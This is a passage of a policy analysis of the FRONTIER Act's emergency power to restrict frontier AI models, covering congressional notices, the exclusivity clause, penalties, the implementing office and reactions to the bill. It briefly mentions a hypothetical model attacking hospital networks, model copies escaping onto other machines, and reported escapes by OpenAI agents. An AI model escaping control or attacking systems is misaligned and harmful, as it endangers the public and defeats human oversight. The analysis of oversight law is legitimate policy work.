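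A restriction that followed the timetable to day 404 would produce seven notices. Five would cover the provisional order, the final order and the three renewals. The other two would cover the replacement of the provisional order by the final one and the end of the restriction. At least twice a year, the Secretary must also report the outcome of every hearing and lawsuit, and any change in Commerce's published methods for judging models.

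Congress would learn much more from these documents than from a one-sentence notice like the opioid renewal, because a committee could ask outside experts whether the finding was sound. The documents must be unclassified as far as practicable, with a classified annex if necessary. The intelligence committees have the most experience of checking classified claims, but they would not receive the documents. The Atlantic Council's proposal did include those committees.

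The bill also would not require anyone to tell Congress if a verifier referred an imminent catastrophic risk and the Secretary decided not to act. A yearly list of referrals and the Secretary's responses would help. The NRC's reports on abnormal occurrences similarly cover events that led to no order.

The public would learn less. The Secretary must publish final orders, renewals and decisions to rescind, but need not publish provisional orders or refusals to rescind, and the bill sets no deadline for publication. The Secretary may remove trade secrets and information that could harm security or public safety, but must describe and justify the redactions. Section 8 does not stop a developer from announcing a provisional order, as Anthropic announced the June restriction. But a developer worried about its reputation might prefer to say nothing, in which case its customers would know only that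 the model had stopped working.

Congress never has to vote on an order. After *Chadha*, it could cancel one only by passing a law, which the President could veto. The Center for American Progress supports a temporary power to restrict models but wants guardrails, including access to the courts and "even congressional overrides". To avoid the veto, Congress could write the law so that orders expire unless it approves them. It might require that vote only for orders that have lasted a year, when the main question may be whether the country needs a permanent law.

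### The exclusivity clause

Section 8 would also be the only lawful way for any federal official, including the President, to restrict a developer's work on a frontier model because of an imminent catastrophic risk. This rule would cover any action with "the purpose or effect" of limiting that work. Officials could not rely on another statute unless it expressly mentioned section 8. An action that broke the rule would be unenforceable, and the developer could ask the district court in Washington to stop it.

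Without such a clause, a Secretary could avoid section 8's deadlines and hearing by going back to export law. The clause would also help a developer in a dispute with the President. In *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer* (1952), the Supreme Court blocked President Truman's seizure of the steel mills. Justice Jackson wrote in an influential concurrence that a President's power is "at its lowest ebb" when he acts against the will of Congress.

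In 1978 Congress made the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the criminal wiretap laws the exclusive means of electronic surveillance within the United States. After the attacks of September 2001, President Bush let the National Security Agency intercept some international communications without the warrants the Act required. The Justice Department argued that Congress had implicitly allowed this when it authorised military force against those responsible for the attacks. In 2008 Congress responded by requiring any further exception to be express, and the FRONTIER Act contains a similar rule. That rule should be easier to enforce against a shutdown than against secret surveillance, because a developer would know immediately that officials had stopped its model.

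**Defence and cyber agencies.** The clause could cause confusion during an attack. If a hosted model began breaking into hospital networks, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency would help the hospitals and the FBI would investigate, but only Commerce could order the developer to shut the model down because of the catastrophic risk. The only official the bill requires the Secretary to consult is the new Under Secretary, and it sets out no procedure for working with other agencies. The AI Kill Switch Act would at least involve the Director of National Intelligence.

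The delay need not be long, since the Secretary could issue a provisional order within hours of a call from another agency. The clause also protects only a developer's own development, deployment and use of a model. It would not stop the FBI from seizing computers that criminals were using to run stolen weights, and it probably would not stop the military from disabling a copy that had escaped onto other people's machines.

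Some literal readings of the clause are harder to defend. If an agency cancelled its own subscription to a model because it feared a catastrophe, it would be limiting the model's deployment and might need an order from Commerce first. The bill's definition of a frontier developer includes companies in foreign commerce, which probably covers some Chinese companies. If a President wanted to sabotage a dangerous training run in China, the clause would seem to require an order from the Secretary of Commerce, even though the Chinese company could ignore it. The President would probably claim constitutional authority as commander in chief. The sponsors could avoid both problems by exempting the government's own purchases and its military and intelligence operations abroad.

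**Other grounds for acting.** The clause applies only when an action rests "in whole or in substantial part" on an imminent catastrophic risk, so officials could most easily avoid it by giving a different reason. Lutnick's June letter cited the risk that foreign military intelligence services would obtain the models, and a Secretary could send much the same letter after the FRONTIER Act became law.

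The developer could argue that the stated reason was not the real one. In June it could have pointed to David Sacks's public remark about a cyber weapon. In *Department of Commerce v. New York* (2019), the Supreme Court stopped an earlier Commerce Secretary from adding a citizenship question to the census because his explanation seemed contrived. But judges rarely look beyond an official's stated reasons, especially on national security. The developer would also have to show that officials feared a disaster large enough to meet the bill's definition, because the clause would not have applied if they had worried only about smaller cyberattacks.

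The clause therefore protects developers least when the allegations are least serious. An official who fears a catastrophe next week must make findings and meet deadlines, while one who fears a smaller or more distant harm can use any other law that fits, perhaps to impose a restriction with no expiry date. Congress could extend the clause to every restriction based on a model's dangerous abilities, but it would then need to give Commerce an ordinary power over lesser risks, or nobody could act on them.

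If courts interpret "imminent" so broadly that almost any material risk counts as "present", the Secretary will be able to issue more orders, but other officials will lose more of their existing powers.

The clause would do little about informal pressure. OpenAI limited its release of GPT-5.6 in June because officials asked it to. Such a request can be meant to restrict a model, so the clause might apply if officials feared an imminent catastrophe. But companies are already free to refuse a request, so making it unenforceable would hardly help them, and few developers would sue an administration whose goodwill they needed.

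The exclusivity clause does not bind the states. A separate section would block new state requirements for developers on risk disclosure, outside audits and incident reporting, but it does not mention emergency shutdowns, so a state legislature could apparently try to create its own shutdown power.

### Penalties

Violating an order could cost a company up to $10 million per violation, with each day counted as a separate violation. Anyone who wilfully violates an order, or wilfully induces someone else to, would risk a fine of up to $1 million per violation, up to 10 years in prison, or both. The Attorney General could also ask for an injunction. The judge would have to grant one if shown proof that a person had violated the order or was about to, even without the usual showing of irreparable harm.

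A $10 million civil penalty is about twice the average daily revenue of a developer that earned $5 billion over three years, the minimum for the "very large" category. For a company with ten times the revenue, it is less than a quarter of a day's revenue. The biggest companies could treat the penalty as a business cost, but the threat of prison would probably do more to deter their executives.

The penalties make the delay in court review more serious. A developer that thinks a provisional order is illegal must obey it for up to 45 days or risk prosecution. In *Touby*, the Supreme Court allowed defendants to challenge a temporary drug ban at trial, even though the statute barred judicial review. The FRONTIER Act, however, expressly forbids courts to re-examine a final order in an enforcement case, and its limits on reviewing provisional orders might have the same effect. A developer could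 rely on *Ex parte Young* (1908), which held that penalties can violate the Constitution if they are so heavy that nobody dares to test a law in court.

### The Under Secretary's independence and budget

Under section 8, the Secretary would issue the order, choose any hearing officer, decide the hearing and make the finding for each renewal. The Secretary would have to consult only the Under Secretary for AI Security, whom the Secretary would appoint and whom the bill does not protect from dismissal.

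*The FRONTIER Act Barely Creates Its Implementing Office* traces the unusual appointment to the June draft, which gave similar duties to a CAISI director whom the Secretary would also have appointed. The sponsors moved the duties to an official with a more senior title, Under Secretary, but did not add Senate confirmation. A developer might challenge the appointment under the exception for constitutional claims, but it would probably lose. The Constitution lets Congress authorise department heads to appoint "inferior officers", and the Secretary would supervise the Under Secretary.

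The same analysis predicts an "unprepared, underpowered office". The Under Secretary would have 180 days to write several sets of rules while building a staff, and would have little power to raise money through fees. CAISI might not be able to help much. The analysis describes it as under-resourced and notes that Chris Fall and Paul Christiano recently left. King is more optimistic about the bill but also wants Congress to invest heavily in CAISI.

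An understaffed office might fail to prepare a full finding within 45 days, which could let a dangerous model return to the market. It might also accept a warning without testing it properly and recommend suspending a safe model.

### Responses to the bill

Much of the public debate has concerned audits and state law, not section 8. *Obernolte, Trahan Introduce Bipartisan FRONTIER Act to Strengthen Oversight of Advanced AI* (Office of Rep. Jay Obernolte, 2026) does not mention the emergency power, and neither do the six sponsors' statements it quotes. Representative Houchin cited the OpenAI agents' escape as a reason for more transparency. Representative Subramanyam called the situation "a four-alarm fire" and the bill an imperfect first step.

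Several AI safety advocates liked the bill much better than the June draft. Mollenkamp reported for CQ Roll Call that the draft would have blocked state laws on AI development for three years. King writes that more than 200 state legislators from 42 states signed a letter opposing that provision. Bullock judged the draft "net-negative as written" because of the provision but strongly praised the narrower July bill. King quotes Nathan Calvin of the advocacy group Encode calling the bill "meaningfully better" than the draft.

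King calls the bill the most promising proposal so far and likes the limited role it gives the government. Private verifiers would do most of the technical work, and Commerce would intervene only when a model presented an imminent catastrophic risk. ARI objects to this arrangement because it leaves the release decision to the developer.

Neither the leading developers nor the main civil liberties groups seem to have published a detailed position on section 8. Anthropic said in June that it would accept a transparent statutory process for blocking unsafe releases. Section 8 would provide a statutory process, but its first 45 days could be largely hidden from the public.

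A civil liberties challenge would probably focus on free speech. In *Junger v. Daley* (2000), a federal appeals court held that the First Amendment protects computer source code because programmers use it to exchange ideas. That reasoning is harder to apply to model weights, which people cannot read the way they read code, but a developer could argue that publishing them is also expression. If a court agreed, it might treat an order against publication as a prior restraint, meaning a ban on speech before a court has found it unlawful. *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a case about film censorship, requires a censor to go to court promptly and prove its case there. Section 8 would instead keep most disputes out of court for up to 45 days.

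The government could answer that it was restricting a dangerous capability, not an idea. That argument would be strongest for a hosted model carrying out cyberattacks, and weaker for a researcher who wanted to publish weights for others to study. The developer could bring this challenge immediately, because it would argue that section 8 itself is unconstitutional.

### Where the bill stands

The U.S. House of Representatives referred the bill, H.R. 9925, to the Energy and Commerce Committee and the Science, Space, and Technology Committee on 23 July 2026, the day it was introduced. The House had recorded no further action by September, and neither committee seems to have approved the bill by early December.

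The current Congress ends on 3 January 2027. If the bill has not passed both chambers by then, its supporters will have to introduce it again. The exclusivity clause would limit the President's own powers, and the bill would need either the President's signature or two-thirds of the votes in each chamber to override a veto.
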